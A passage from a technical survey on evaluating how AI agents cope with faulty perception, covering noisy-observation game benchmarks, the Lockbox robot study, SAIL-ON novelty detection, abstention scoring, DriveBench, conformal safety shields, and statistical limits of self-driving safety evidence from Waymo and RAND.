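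Each of five models played 50 games on each of three grid sizes. Gemini 3 Pro won 50 per cent of games on the 6 × 6 grid, 28 per cent on the 8 × 8 grid and 38 per cent on the 10 × 10 grid. GPT-5.2's win rate fell from 48 to 40 to 26 per cent as the grid grew, and its average score fell from 5.5 to −28.3. Qwen3 won one of its 150 games. With 50 games per grid size, differences of ten percentage points between models could easily be due to chance.

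When Pezeshkpour and Hruschka switched off every defect except false readings, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did better with moderate noise than with none. Each model played only five games at each noise level, so one game changes the result by 20 percentage points. On its own, this is very weak evidence that noise can help.

### When worse information helps

A study with a real robot gives more reason to take this possibility seriously. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026) used a Lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts that block one another in a hidden pattern. OpenAI's model o1 chose which part to move, a robot arm moved it, and the model received a new observation. The model had 20 steps to free the last part. There were ten trials with each of three types of observation: colour pictures, colour pictures with depth, and a correct written description of every part's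 position.

The model solved 80 per cent of the puzzles with each kind of information, but it took 11 steps to reach that level with colour pictures and 15 with a perfect written description. It was slower with the description even though it misread the outcome of its moves in about 5 per cent of steps, compared with about 22 per cent with colour pictures and 27 per cent with depth added. A strategy modelled on human behaviour solved every puzzle from the same description, so the description contained enough information.

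Zenkri and Brock suspected that the misreadings were helping. They tested this in a simulation with another model, GPT-4o, by sometimes telling it the opposite of what its last move had done, without changing the puzzle. The model solved 23.3 per cent of puzzles with correct information. Its success rate peaked at roughly 66 per cent, about 2.85 times as high, when 40 per cent of the reported outcomes were false, and fell with more noise.

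Their explanation is that accurate information can keep a model stuck. If a part doesn't move, the model receives the same description and tends to repeat the same series of moves. A false report changes the description and may lead the model to try something else. With perfect information, about 80 per cent of trials contained a repeated sequence of three or more moves. This figure was about 26 per cent lower at the noise level where the model did best. Trials with repetition succeeded less often.

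The robot experiment included only ten trials per kind of information, and the robot and the simulation used different models, both now old. Zenkri and Brock present the loops as a plausible but unproven explanation of the robot's results. A useful control would keep the perfect description and replace some of the model's moves with random ones. If that helped just as much, the benefit would come from variety in the model's actions rather than from perception.

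Even so, the study undermines the assumption that better sensing always leads to better action. The agent in the invented example above gained 9 points when given the true state, but o1 gained nothing and became slower. A tester who used o1's change in score to measure the harm from misperception would conclude that there was none, when in fact misperception was partly hiding another fault. Developers who improve only the sensors of such a system could make it perform worse, so they need to test the whole system after each change. This does not justify noisy sensors in cars, because a wrong move in the Lockbox wastes one step, while a car that detects a nonexistent obstacle may brake hard in front of a truck.

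### What an error costs

Few of these tests attach a cost to errors that depends on how much harm they would do.

| Test | Cost of an error |
|---|---|
| STOCKTAKE | Dollars, such as $20 for each unit of unmet demand |
| Noisy grid game | Lost points and energy, but the average score covers only games that the model won |
| CARLA driving score | A reduction for each infraction |
| HomeSafeBench | The same for every missed hazard |
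| VIGIL | A failed task, whatever a false report might lead to |
| MNIST-PRO | A wrong answer |
| Lockbox | A lost step |

STOCKTAKE comes closest to using consequence weights, although its costs are commercial and don't include physical harm. The average score in the noisy grid game excludes games in which the model repeatedly walks into hazards and never finds the door, which are the games that matter most for safety.

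Weighting hazards by severity could change the ranking of models on HomeSafeBench without any new experiments. GPT-5.5 found slightly more of the hazards than Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, 31.2 against 29.9 per cent. It found 57.1 per cent of the tripping hazards, against 39.8 per cent for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, but only 9.0 per cent of the fire hazards, against 43.3 per cent. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro would rank higher if fire hazards counted for much more than tripping hazards.

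## Testing whether an agent notices that its perception may be wrong

An agent that misreads a scene can still act safely if it recognises that it may be wrong. Many agents fail to recognise this. The model in MNIST-PRO, for example, rarely revised a wrong digit. Accuracy scores don't measure whether an agent notices its possible errors. A test for this has to reward the agent for doubting a wrong perception and penalise it for doubting a correct one, since an agent that doubts everything makes no progress.

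### An unannounced change

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, built a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) around this problem. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) describes how some teams in the programme generate novelties and others build agents that must detect, characterise and cope with them. A novelty is anything that violates an assumption in the agent's model of the world. The programme sorts novelties into eight levels, from new objects and agents up to new rules, goals and events.

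Each trial is a series of tasks that starts out normal. At a point the agent doesn't know in advance, the evaluators introduce one novelty, which stays until the end of the trial. After the trial, they reset the agent to its original state so it cannot carry what it learned into the next one.

Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *NovPhy*, apply this protocol to the video game Angry Birds, in which the player shoots birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. Their novelties include inverted gravity and a fan that blows objects off course. They use the programme's two measures of detection:

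correct detection rate = trials with a first alarm after the change / all trials

detection delay = average number of novel tasks up to and including the first correct alarm.

The delay is averaged over only the trials in which the agent correctly detects the novelty. Suppose an agent plays four trials. It reports the novelty on the second novel task in the first trial and on the fourth in the second, raises a false alarm before the change in the third, and notices nothing in the last. Its correct detection rate is 50 per cent and its delay is three tasks. To measure performance after the change, Gamage and colleagues calculate the share of novel tasks the agent passes, first over all of them and then over the last few. The first share is higher when the agent adapts quickly, and the second shows the level it finally reaches.

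The 47 human players detected the novelty correctly in 96 per cent of trials, with a delay of 1.07 tasks. The best program, Datalab, did so in about 45 per cent, with a delay of about eight tasks, and a program that shot at random reached 28 per cent. The comparison favours the people because they played at most four normal tasks per trial, while the programs played up to 40 and so had more chances to raise a false alarm. A player with a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm on each task would avoid one 96 per cent of the time over two normal tasks, but only 67 per cent of the time over 20.

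The delay can also be misleading on its own. A program called Pig Shooter had the shortest delay, about five tasks, but it correctly detected the novelty in only 15 per cent of trials.

These programs detected novelties by monitoring how often they passed. Gamage and colleagues designed the tasks so that the old solution stops working after the change, and they acknowledge that this makes detection trivial, because an agent only has to notice that it has started to fail. A self-driving car would have to detect a change before it causes crashes. The protocol also tests only permanent changes. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) distinguishes these from anomalies, which occur once and in one place. A perception challenge would need trials with both.

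### Detection and performance in Monopoly

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* how their agent performed in the programme's Monopoly trials. In each trial, run by independent evaluators, the agent played 100 games against three simple opponents. The evaluators introduced a change, or novelty, before one of the games and kept the details secret. Class novelties add new kinds of objects or actions, attribute novelties change values such as rents, and representation novelties rearrange the properties on the board or their colour groups. Before any change, the agent won 76 per cent of its games.

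| Type of novelty | Correctly detected: easy / medium / hard (%) | Games won after the change: easy / medium / hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 40 / 47 / 48 | 71 / 65 / 29 |
| Attribute | 90 / 90 / 75 | 70 / 94 / 62 |
| Representation | 52 / 32 / 32 | 75 / 78 / 82 |

Detection rates and win rates did not predict each other well, so a challenge has to report both. The agent correctly detected hard representation novelties in only a third of trials, yet it won more often than before. It evaluates each move using the current board, so it can probably adjust to a new layout without recognising that anything has changed. With hard class novelties, it detected the change twice as often as its best competitor (48 against 24 per cent) but won only 29 per cent of games, while the best competing win rate was 43 per cent.

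The programme's official measure of reaction divides the agent's win rate after the change by a baseline agent's win rate before the change. A strong agent can score well on this measure without adapting. Comparing the agent's win rate after the change with its own earlier win rate, as in the paragraph above, avoids this problem.

The high detection rates for attributes are also partly due to the test's design. The game gives the agent some values directly, so it can detect a new rent by comparing two numbers. It has to infer other changes. To detect loaded dice, for instance, it estimates how likely each number is and updates the estimate after every roll. A self-driving car's task is closer to this, because the car gets no direct signal that its camera has become unreliable.

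### Novelty in the world and novelty in the sensor

Many of the programme's domains gave agents clean observations. In NovPhy, for example, an agent can request a list of every object on the screen, with its outline and colour. Such tests measure whether an agent notices that the world has changed, but they don't include cases where only its view of the world has changed.

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, separate the two. Let w be the state of the world and P the process by which sensors turn it into an observation, P(w). A state is a world novelty if it differs by more than a threshold δ from every state in the agent's experience E:

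min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over all w′ in E,

where D measures difference in ways that matter for the task. An observation novelty meets the same condition when D compares what the sensors deliver. An agent novelty occurs when the agent itself classes the observation as new. If the agent assigns the observation to the wrong familiar category, there is no agent novelty, however strange the scene.

Applied to driving, the combinations look like this:

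| Kind of novelty | World | Sensor data | Agent's verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | New | New | New | An unfamiliar vehicle that the car flags as unknown |
| Ignored | New | New | Familiar | The same vehicle, labelled as an ordinary car |
| Imperceptible | New | Familiar | Usually familiar | Ice that looks exactly like a wet road |
| Faux | Familiar | New | Either | A well-known street seen through a cracked lens |

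An agent should respond differently to a change it cannot yet sense than to a fault in its own sensors. A car cannot detect an imperceptible change in the road until its wheels slip, so a fair test measures the delay from when the sensors could first register the change. Gamage and colleagues found that human players were also slower to detect changes that they couldn't see before interacting with an object. If the camera lens is cracked, the car should treat its camera as unreliable and leave its model of the street unchanged.

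Doctor and colleagues describe what happens when an agent cannot tell a change in its sensor readings from a change in the world. Developers built an underwater robot in a simulator where the readings changed only when the world did. At sea, many different readings correspond to the same situation, so software that relies on the simulator's assumption keeps reporting discrepancies and replanning, and the robot may freeze or drift off course. The developers solved the problem by grouping sensor readings into ranges before the planning software used them.

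Some real changes don't affect an agent's performance. Boult and colleagues tested an agent that balances a pole on a moving cart. Reasonable changes in gravity did not affect its performance, even though it kept using the old value, but a sideways force on the cart did. A test that gave points for detecting every change would therefore encourage useless alarms. Estimates of which errors endanger a self-driving car's plan could help testers decide which alarms to reward.

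### Half marks for giving up

*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) extends the programme's approach to a simulated air strike. Software controls a fighter jet that has to destroy an ammunition store defended by two missile launchers. The novelty may be a longer missile range, or the jet's sensors may stop transmitting or send false data. The jet scores 1 if it destroys the target within the time limit and without friendly casualties, 0.5 if it aborts in time without casualties, and 0 if it loses friendly forces or runs out of time.

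Chadwick and colleagues interpret a score of 0.5 as a sign that the agent detected the novelty and understood it just well enough to justify aborting. The score alone is not enough evidence for this, because an agent that aborts every mission would also score 0.5. Testers can expose such an agent by including missions without novelty and penalising it for aborting them. They could also log whether the agent reported a problem before it turned back.

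Scoring a justified stop at 0.5 implies a judgement about how bad failure is. An agent that carries on with probability p of success has an expected score of p. It therefore does better by attacking whenever its chance of success is above 50 per cent, even though failure may mean losing the aircraft. That threshold would be reckless for a car. If a justified stop scored 0.99, the car would do better by driving on only if its chance of getting through safely were above 99 per cent.

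### The price of abstaining

The usual way to score abstention is to plot the error rate against the share of cases the system accepts. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, credit El-Yaniv with formalising this trade-off in 2010. The two quantities are

coverage = cases accepted / all cases

selective risk = errors among accepted cases / cases accepted.

In this invented example, a car's software labels 1,000 objects and assigns each label a confidence. The developer raises the confidence required before the car acts on a label. Each error adds 100 to the total loss, and the last two columns show that total for two different abstention penalties.

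| Coverage | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Loss if abstaining costs 1 | Loss if abstaining costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5.0% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 18 | 2.0% | 1,900 | 2,300 |
| 70% | 7 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| 40% | 2 | 0.5% | 800 | 3,200 |

The car should accept only 40 per cent of labels if the penalty for abstaining is low, and 70 per cent if the penalty is 5. The curve falls this steeply only because most errors have low confidence. If errors had the same confidence as correct labels, the selective risk would stay near 5 per cent however many labels the software rejected.

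If a single perception has probability p of being wrong, and the penalties for an error and for abstaining are w and c, the car should abstain when pw is greater than c. The penalty c depends heavily on where the car is. Stopping in a quiet side street delays one passenger, but stopping in a motorway lane risks a rear-end collision, and stopping in front of an ambulance may harm somebody who is nowhere near the car. A test that assigns one fixed penalty to abstention would ignore this difference. Pulling over also depends on perception, because the car must first find a safe place to stop.

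Even a low abstention rate can be intolerable. A car that processes ten images a second and stops for one in every 1,000 would stop every 100 seconds on average. Testers should therefore count interventions per kilometre or per hour, and distinguish brief slowdowns from full stops.

Pairing each solvable case with an unsolvable one keeps agents that always answer or always abstain from scoring well. *Dr. No* (2026) uses such pairs and reports "dual accuracy", the share of pairs in which a model answers the solvable question correctly and abstains on its unsolvable twin. A model that is right on 80 per cent of the solvable questions and abstains on 70 per cent of the twins has a dual accuracy between 50 and 70 per cent, depending on how often it fails both questions in a pair. A driving version could show the same crossing through a clean lens and through one covered in mud.

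### Do models admit that they cannot see?

Xie, Kong and colleagues built DriveBench to find out whether vision-language models base their answers about driving on the pictures (*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, 2025). They tested 12 models on normal pictures, on pictures with 15 kinds of corruption such as fog and camera failure, and on completely black pictures.

GPT-4o correctly answered 59.0 per cent of multiple-choice questions about what was happening around the car when given normal pictures, and 59.5 per cent when given black ones. It kept about 95 per cent of its score on open-ended questions about prediction and planning when it had no visual information. People did much worse when the pictures were corrupted. The models could guess because the questions often named the camera and gave an object's position in the picture, and because most traffic goes straight ahead. Xie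 and colleagues rebalanced the answers to make guessing harder, but these hints remained.

The models seldom mentioned the corruption unless the question did. When the question mentioned it, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 13 percentage points on dark pictures, and LLaVA-NeXT's fell by an average of about 20 points. The models now sometimes answered that the picture did not allow a reliable judgement. Ordinary accuracy scoring counts such an answer as wrong, so a model can lose points for admitting uncertainty more often.

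An agent can also recognise a fault without acting on it. When asked directly, LLaVA-1.5 correctly named the type of weather corruption in 60 to 70 per cent of cases, but it still answered "going ahead" to questions about movement under every kind of corruption.

The models in DriveBench are now old, but newer ones have similar trouble in other settings. Madhusudhan and colleagues took questions from university-level exams and long documents, and made about half of them unanswerable by hiding, damaging or contradicting the evidence. The results below are for the exam questions. In the last row for each model, a second copy of the model checked the first copy's answer and could replace it with "I don't know".

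| Model and instructions | Correct on answerable questions (%) | Abstained on unanswerable ones (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 60.7 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warned about wrong answers | 59.7 | 41.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a checker | 38.2 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5, ordinary prompt | 68.3 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5, warned about wrong answers | 61.8 | 37.2 |
| GPT-5, with a checker | 53.6 | 61.7 |

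The warning helped and reduced Claude's accuracy only slightly, while the checker made both models reject many questions they could have answered. No system exceeded 65 per cent on both measures. The models tended to abstain when the evidance was missing entirely, but they still tried to interpret evidence that was damaged or contradictory. Damaged evidence is the more common problem for a car, because its camera is more often dirty or dazzled by light than not working at all.

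The models that screened the questions came from the same families as the models tested, which is one weakness of this test. Three people also checked a sample of 200 cases from each half of the benchmark.

Other tests had similar results. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026), models answered questions about spatial arrangements, some of them hidden from view. No model had both precision and recall above 55 per cent in deciding when to abstain. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) removed the picture from 300 yes-or-no questions. Qwen3-8B was then right half the time because it in effect answered "no" to everything, and it never answered "unknown". Defaulting to "no" would be dangerous for an agent that has to judge whether there is a pedestrian ahead. According to the paper, the way the evaluator reads open-ended answers may contribute to such extreme results.

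Warning a model in the prompt that an image will be unreliable is also unrealistic for driving, because a car on the road gets no such warning. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) therefore tests whether models abstain without any hint, using 1,203 answerable and 1,151 unanswerable questions.

### Checking perceptions against common sense

A separate program can check a model's output when the model gives no sign that it may be wrong. Gilpin's *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures* presents "reasonableness monitors" that do this. A monitor translates a perception such as "a woman crossing the street" into a simple structure made up of a person, the action "move" and a place. It then looks up facts about these things in a common-sense database and applies rules to them. Under one rule, a movement is reasonable if the thing that moves is animate and near the place.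 The monitor outputs a verdict and the reasons for it.

In one example, the software labelled an object from nuScenes as an adult pedestrian. The object is 1.64 metres tall and a little over 60 centimetres wide and deep. The monitor accepts the label because these dimensions are plausible for an adult and adults often walk on streets. A height of four metres would be a reason to reject it.

Each subsystem of the car has its own monitor, and a program called the synthesizer reconciles the monitors' conclusions. Gilpin illustrates this with a simulation based on the crash in Tempe. The vision system's monitor finds its labels inconsistent and recommends discounting them. The lidar monitor reports a large moving object and recommends avoiding it, while the driving history supports continuing. The synthesizer ranks passenger safety above comfort and efficiency, so it follows the lidar monitor's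 recommendation. Because the car is moving too fast to stop suddenly, the synthesizer recommends slowing down and swerving.

This approach works well for errors that contradict information available to the car, such as a traffic light that moves along with a truck. It is weaker against plausible errors, such as mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign of the usual size at the roadside, because these don't violate common sense. In an open world, the monitor may also reject something strange but real, such as a person in a four-metre carnival costume. A safe design would respond to an "unreasonable" judgment with caution and never ignore the object because of it.

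The rules need testing too. One of Gilpin's illustrative rules defines a threat as an object that is large, nearby and moving. Taken literally, this rule would not count a person lying still on the road as a threat. The slides do not include data on how often the monitors catch errors or raise false alarms. A perception challenge could measure both by giving the monitors rare but correct perceptions along with wrong ones.

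### From one estimate to a set of possible states

Monitors flag a doubtful perception but come with no guarantee of how often they will be right. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) try to get closer to a numerical guarantee in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. Their example is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line as one of five values and its heading as one of three, which gives 15 possible states. The aircraft can go straight, left or right, and wind may push it off course.

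The method replaces the network's single best guess with a set of states that probably includes the true one. To decide how large the set must be, it uses conformal prediction, which works on pictures that the network did not see in training and whose true states are known. For each of these calibration pictures, the standard version of the algorithm calculates

score = 1 − probability the network gave to the true state.

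A high score means that the network gave the true state a low probability. Suppose there are 99 calibration pictures and the user wants the set to include the true state 95 per cent of the time. The algorithm sorts the scores and takes the 95th smallest, say 0.90. For each new picture, it then includes every state to which the network gives a probability of at least 0.10. If the network gives 0.60 to "on the line", 0.32 to "slightly left" and less than 0.10 to every other state, the set contains the first two.

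If the new picture comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no higher than the 95th smallest calibration score, in which case the set includes the true state. This holds even for a poor network, though its sets will be larger.

The second component is the shield, a filter that blocks dangerous actions. For every state and action, a program calculates the lowest probability of failure the aircraft could achieve over the next few steps if its perception were perfect from then on. The shield allows the action only if this probability is at most a limit λ. Since any state in the set could be the true one, the aircraft may take only actions that the shield allows in all of them. If the shield allows all three actions in "on the line" but only straight and right in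 "slightly left", the aircraft may go straight or right. If the set contains "far left", where the shield allows only right, and "far right", where it allows only left, no action remains, which Scarbro and colleagues call being stuck.

### What the experiments found

Scarbro and colleagues placed a small simulated robot at random positions on a virtual taxiway and took 5,500 pictures. They used 60 per cent for training and 15 per cent for calibration, and divided the rest between validation and testing. They recorded how often each true state produced each set of possible states, then used these frequencies to calculate the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and succeeding over up to 30 steps. They did this for set guarantees of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent and for values of λ between 0.1 and 0.3. They compared the results with those of a shield that used only the network's best guess.

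The sets generally reduced the probability of failure. With a 95 per cent guarantee, the aircraft seldom got stuck and completed more runs than the comparison. With a 99 or 99.5 per cent guarantee, the sets were larger, and the aircraft was very likely to get stuck and completed fewer runs. This is the same trade-off between error and coverage, but in a system whose actions affect what it sees next.

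The failure rate is lower partly because a run ends when the aircraft gets stuck, after which it can no longer fail. Whether getting stuck is safe depends on what happens next, since an aircraft stopped on an active runway is still in danger. Scarbro and colleagues suggest taking another picture, stopping or calling a human operator, but their experiment does not include a fallback.

The calculation also draws a new set at each step, using only the true state at that moment. If errors tend to persist from one step to the next, as they might with lasting glare, several bad sets in a row are more likely than calculated.

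### Where the guarantee stops

Scarbro and colleagues are careful about what they have proved. Their theorem covers an aircraft with perfect perception that never gets stuck. If every allowed action meets the limit λ, the probability of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ.

With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, this bound is about 96 per cent, too high to give much assurance. With λ = 0.001 it is about 3 per cent, but a shield that strict would block more actions. The bound is a worst case, and the actual risk may be much lower.

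For imperfect perception, they aim for a weaker, local guarantee that the chosen action has, say, a 95 per cent chance of leaving a safe way to continue if perception is perfect afterwards, but they do not prove even this. The guarantee for the sets also applies to only one picture at a time. If misses were independent, an aircraft's 95 per cent sets would have a 79 per cent chance of missing the true state at least once in 30 pictures, although one miss need not cause a failure.

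The local guarantee fails because the calibration pictures come from an aircraft that acts at random without a shield. Once the shield changes its actions, the aircraft visits different states and sees different pictures from those used for calibration. Scarbro and colleagues propose collecting new data with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating the process, but they leave it to future work to find out whether this restores the guarantee.

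A change in the source of the pictures can make the sets much less reliable, as an invented example shows. Suppose 90 per cent of calibration pictures are clear and 10 per cent have glare. The sets include the true state for 99 per cent of clear pictures and 59 per cent of those with glare, so the average is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95, which matches the guarantee. If the aircraft then operates at sunset and half its pictures have glare, the average falls to 0.79, even though the network hasn't changed. The aircraft can't tell from any single set that the guarantee no longer holds.

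A novelty can break the guarantee. If a fuel truck stands on the taxiway, none of the 15 states describes the situation, so no set of them can contain the true state. Adding states helps only with hazards somebody has thought of, and it makes the method harder to use because each new state roughly doubles the number of possible sets, which is 32,767 with 15 states. Scarbro and colleagues suggest calculating allowed actions only for the sets that occur.

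### Can safety in an open world be proved?

Standard safety engineering starts with known hazards and the failure rates of components such as brakes. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University who contributed to SAIL-ON's hierarchy of novelties, argues that including perception would require a system that measures its own uncertainty accurately. He considers this solved for situations like those in the training data, but not for new ones. A novelty detector works only if its internal representation separates new things from familiar ones, and he sees no way to guarantee this for things nobody has seen. He adds that prediction has the same problem, since animals, toddlers and riders of newly invented vehicles move in ways that no dataset fully covers.

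The fuel truck supports his argument, as does Boult and colleagues' point that any list of novelties a program can generate forms a closed world. Passing a generated test, however large, therefore cannot prove that an agent will notice every novelty outside it.

Supporters of bounded guarantees accept this and make a narrower claim. A proof can show that an aircraft is safe if its pictures resemble the calibration data, its state is one of the 15 and the wind stays within the modelled range. Engineers can check each condition, and if one fails, they know where to look. Dietterich himself has suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions" and measuring progress by how far researchers can reduce the assumptions. On this view, he and the supporters disagree less about the mathematics than about how reassuring it is.

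A perception challenge can make the bounded claim more useful by deliberately breaking its assumptions. Testers could run the taxiing system at sunset, with a smeared lens and with a truck in the way, then measure how soon it notices the problem and whether its fallback is safe. These tests would show whether the system keeps acting with confidence when its guarantee no longer applies, though they would not prove that it is safe in untested cases.

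For the years after deployment, Dietterich recommends Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, which treats safety as something an organisation must keep restoring by monitoring near misses, finding their causes and updating the design. He says budget cuts and turnover among the staff responsible are often the biggest threat to that work.

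## What a test score says about failures in the world

A car that fails 20 of 100 generated scenes has a failure rate of 20 per cent on those scenes, but passengers and regulators want to know its failure rate per drive or per mile on real roads. To estimate that rate from the test result, a tester must know how often each kind of scene occurs, and needs evidence that a car that fails in a simulator would also fail on a real road.

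### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability p. Its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, because a system with a higher rate would almost certainly have failed at least once. Solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

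If a car handles 1,000 flooded roads without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails on at most 0.3 per cent of such roads. This bound assumes that the trials are independent, but generated scenes often aren't. If the 1,000 floods are variants of ten recorded ones, and the car's success depends mainly on which original it gets, the tester has something closer to ten trials, and the bound rises to about 26 per cent.

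*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to traffic deaths. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

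The distance needed to demonstrate the cars' death rate depends on the confidence required. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components, which would lower the requirement to 64 million miles, while 99 per cent would raise it to 422 million. Showing that the cars cause deaths at half the rate of human drivers would take twice the distance.

A real fleet will eventually have fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far it must drive to measure its fatality rate to within 20 per cent. The measurement requires about 96 deaths. A fleet with the same fatality rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years, and a safer fleet would need even longer.

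By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven over 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock had called impossible to cover before a public launch. Waymo covered much of it after its launch, with paying passengers. The record also includes a death. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025 and fell, and another car then hit the motorcyclist and drove off. This death counts even if the Waymo did nothing wrong, because the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death in n miles, the upper bound on the death rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the fleet needs 435 million miles.

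Pooling the miles also assumes a constant failure rate. Waymo's software changed many times over those miles, and an update introduced the school-bus fault, so a long clean record for old versions is weak evidence about a new one.

Serious injuries are frequent enough for a more useful comparison. Waymo publishes its crashes by city, along with a crash rate for human drivers adjusted for where its cars drive. Up to March 2026, it had no crashes with a serious injury or death in three of its five cities. The expected numbers and bounds below are calculated from its figures.

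| City | Million miles | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | 95% upper bound for Waymo, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0.15 | 7.8 | 0.06 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0.17 | 2.7 | 0.19 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 0.56 |

Waymo lists the reduction as 100 per cent in all three. In Los Angeles the upper bound on the cars' rate is well below the human rate, so the cars are very probably safer there. In Atlanta, which first appears in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), human drivers would have had a 29 per cent chance of the same clean record.

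### Crashes are not misperceptions

A crash rate applies only to the driving that produced it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Counting only crashes serious enough that people would normally report them, it found 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Jacobs explains in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that the cars stayed off highways and mostly used slow streets. Half of their crashes happened where the speed limit was under 25 miles an hour, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes. A larger share of Waymo's crashes also happened in the dark, although this may only mean that robotaxis do more of their driving at night.

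Most of the crashes also give little evidence of what the car perceived. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. In another case, a routing error took a Waymo onto a freeway it was not cleared to use. It stopped in the right-hand lane, and two other vehicles collided when one tried to get around it.

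The count therefore includes many mistakes by other drivers and leaves out every misperception that did no damage, so it cannot replace a perception challenge. A challenge tests misperceptions directly, but its cases are deliberately unlike ordinary driving.

### Testing rare scenes on purpose

Importance sampling is the standard way to convert results on unusual cases into a rate for ordinary driving. The tester runs dangerous scenes more often than they occur on the road, then gives each result less weight to compensate. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x on the road, q(x) its probability in the test, and f(x) equal 1 if the car fails and 0 if it doesn't. For n scenes drawn according to q, the estimated failure rate on the road is

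r̂ = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ).

On average this gives the true rate, provided that the test can produce every scene in which the car might fail.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that thick smoke occurs in 1 of 10,000 drives and the car fails in it 20 per cent of the time. Smoke then adds 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002 to the failure rate, or 2 failures per 100,000 drives. A tester who runs 1,000 drives and puts smoke in half of them will see about 100 failures in smoke. The tester weights each one by 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, the real frequency of smoke divided by its frequency in the test, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002. If the car fails only in smoke, the tester would need about 5.6 million randomly chosen drives to get an equally precise result.

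This saving depends on knowing how often smoke occurs. If the figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from four sightings in 40,000 recorded drives, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.6 in 10,000. The failure rate then lies between roughly 0.5 and 5 per 100,000 drives, and further tests in smoke will hardly narrow that range. To narrow it, the tester has to count how often smoke occurs in more drives, either on the road or in recordings.

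We can't infer the failure rate on the road from the 20 per cent without knowing how often the test scenes occur there. Liu and colleagues, whose SCENGE scenes caused collisions in 82 per cent of runs, don't estimate how often such scenes occur. A car that fails 82 per cent of them is unfit for use if they turn up in one drive in a thousand, but other dangers matter far more if they turn up in one drive in a billion.

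The sum leaves out kinds of scene that nobody thought of. Because q is zero for these scenes, no weight can correct for their absence.

Statisticians can sometimes use the Good–Turing estimate to work out how much a test is missing. If 100,000 recorded drives contain 30 kinds of oddity that appear exactly once, about 30 in 100,000 future drives will contain a kind that the recordings lack. This requires a consistent way of deciding what counts as a kind, and it doesn't reveal what the missing kinds are or how the car would handle them. Still, organisers who published the figure would give readers some idea of how often cars on the road will meet something the test lacks.

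### The curse of rarity

Importance sampling works well in the smoke example because only one thing varies. In a scene with ten other vehicles, each vehicle's behaviour has its own weight, and if the vehicles act independently, the scene's weight is the product of all ten. If each vehicle's weight is either 2 or ½, the product can range from about 0.001 to about 1,000. A few scenes with large weights then dominate the estimate, and repeating the test can give a very different answer.

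*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) treats this as part of a general problem. Dangerous events are so rare, and the environment has so many variables, that most data contain very little information about them. In safety-critical perception tasks, common examples often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data typically handle ratios below a thousand to one. A dangerous series of misclassifications is even rarer than any single error in it. Improving the car also leaves fewer failures to learn from.

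Their main remedy for testing is dense deep reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. Here the software controls the traffic around the tested car and learns which manoeuvres endanger it. Most moments in traffic provide no information about this, so the dense version trains only on the critical ones.

Liu and Feng calculate how much this can help. At each step of training, the software uses a batch of examples to estimate how it should adjust itself. If a share 10⁻ʳ of the examples is critical, then

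variance using all examples ≥ 10ʳ × variance using only critical ones.

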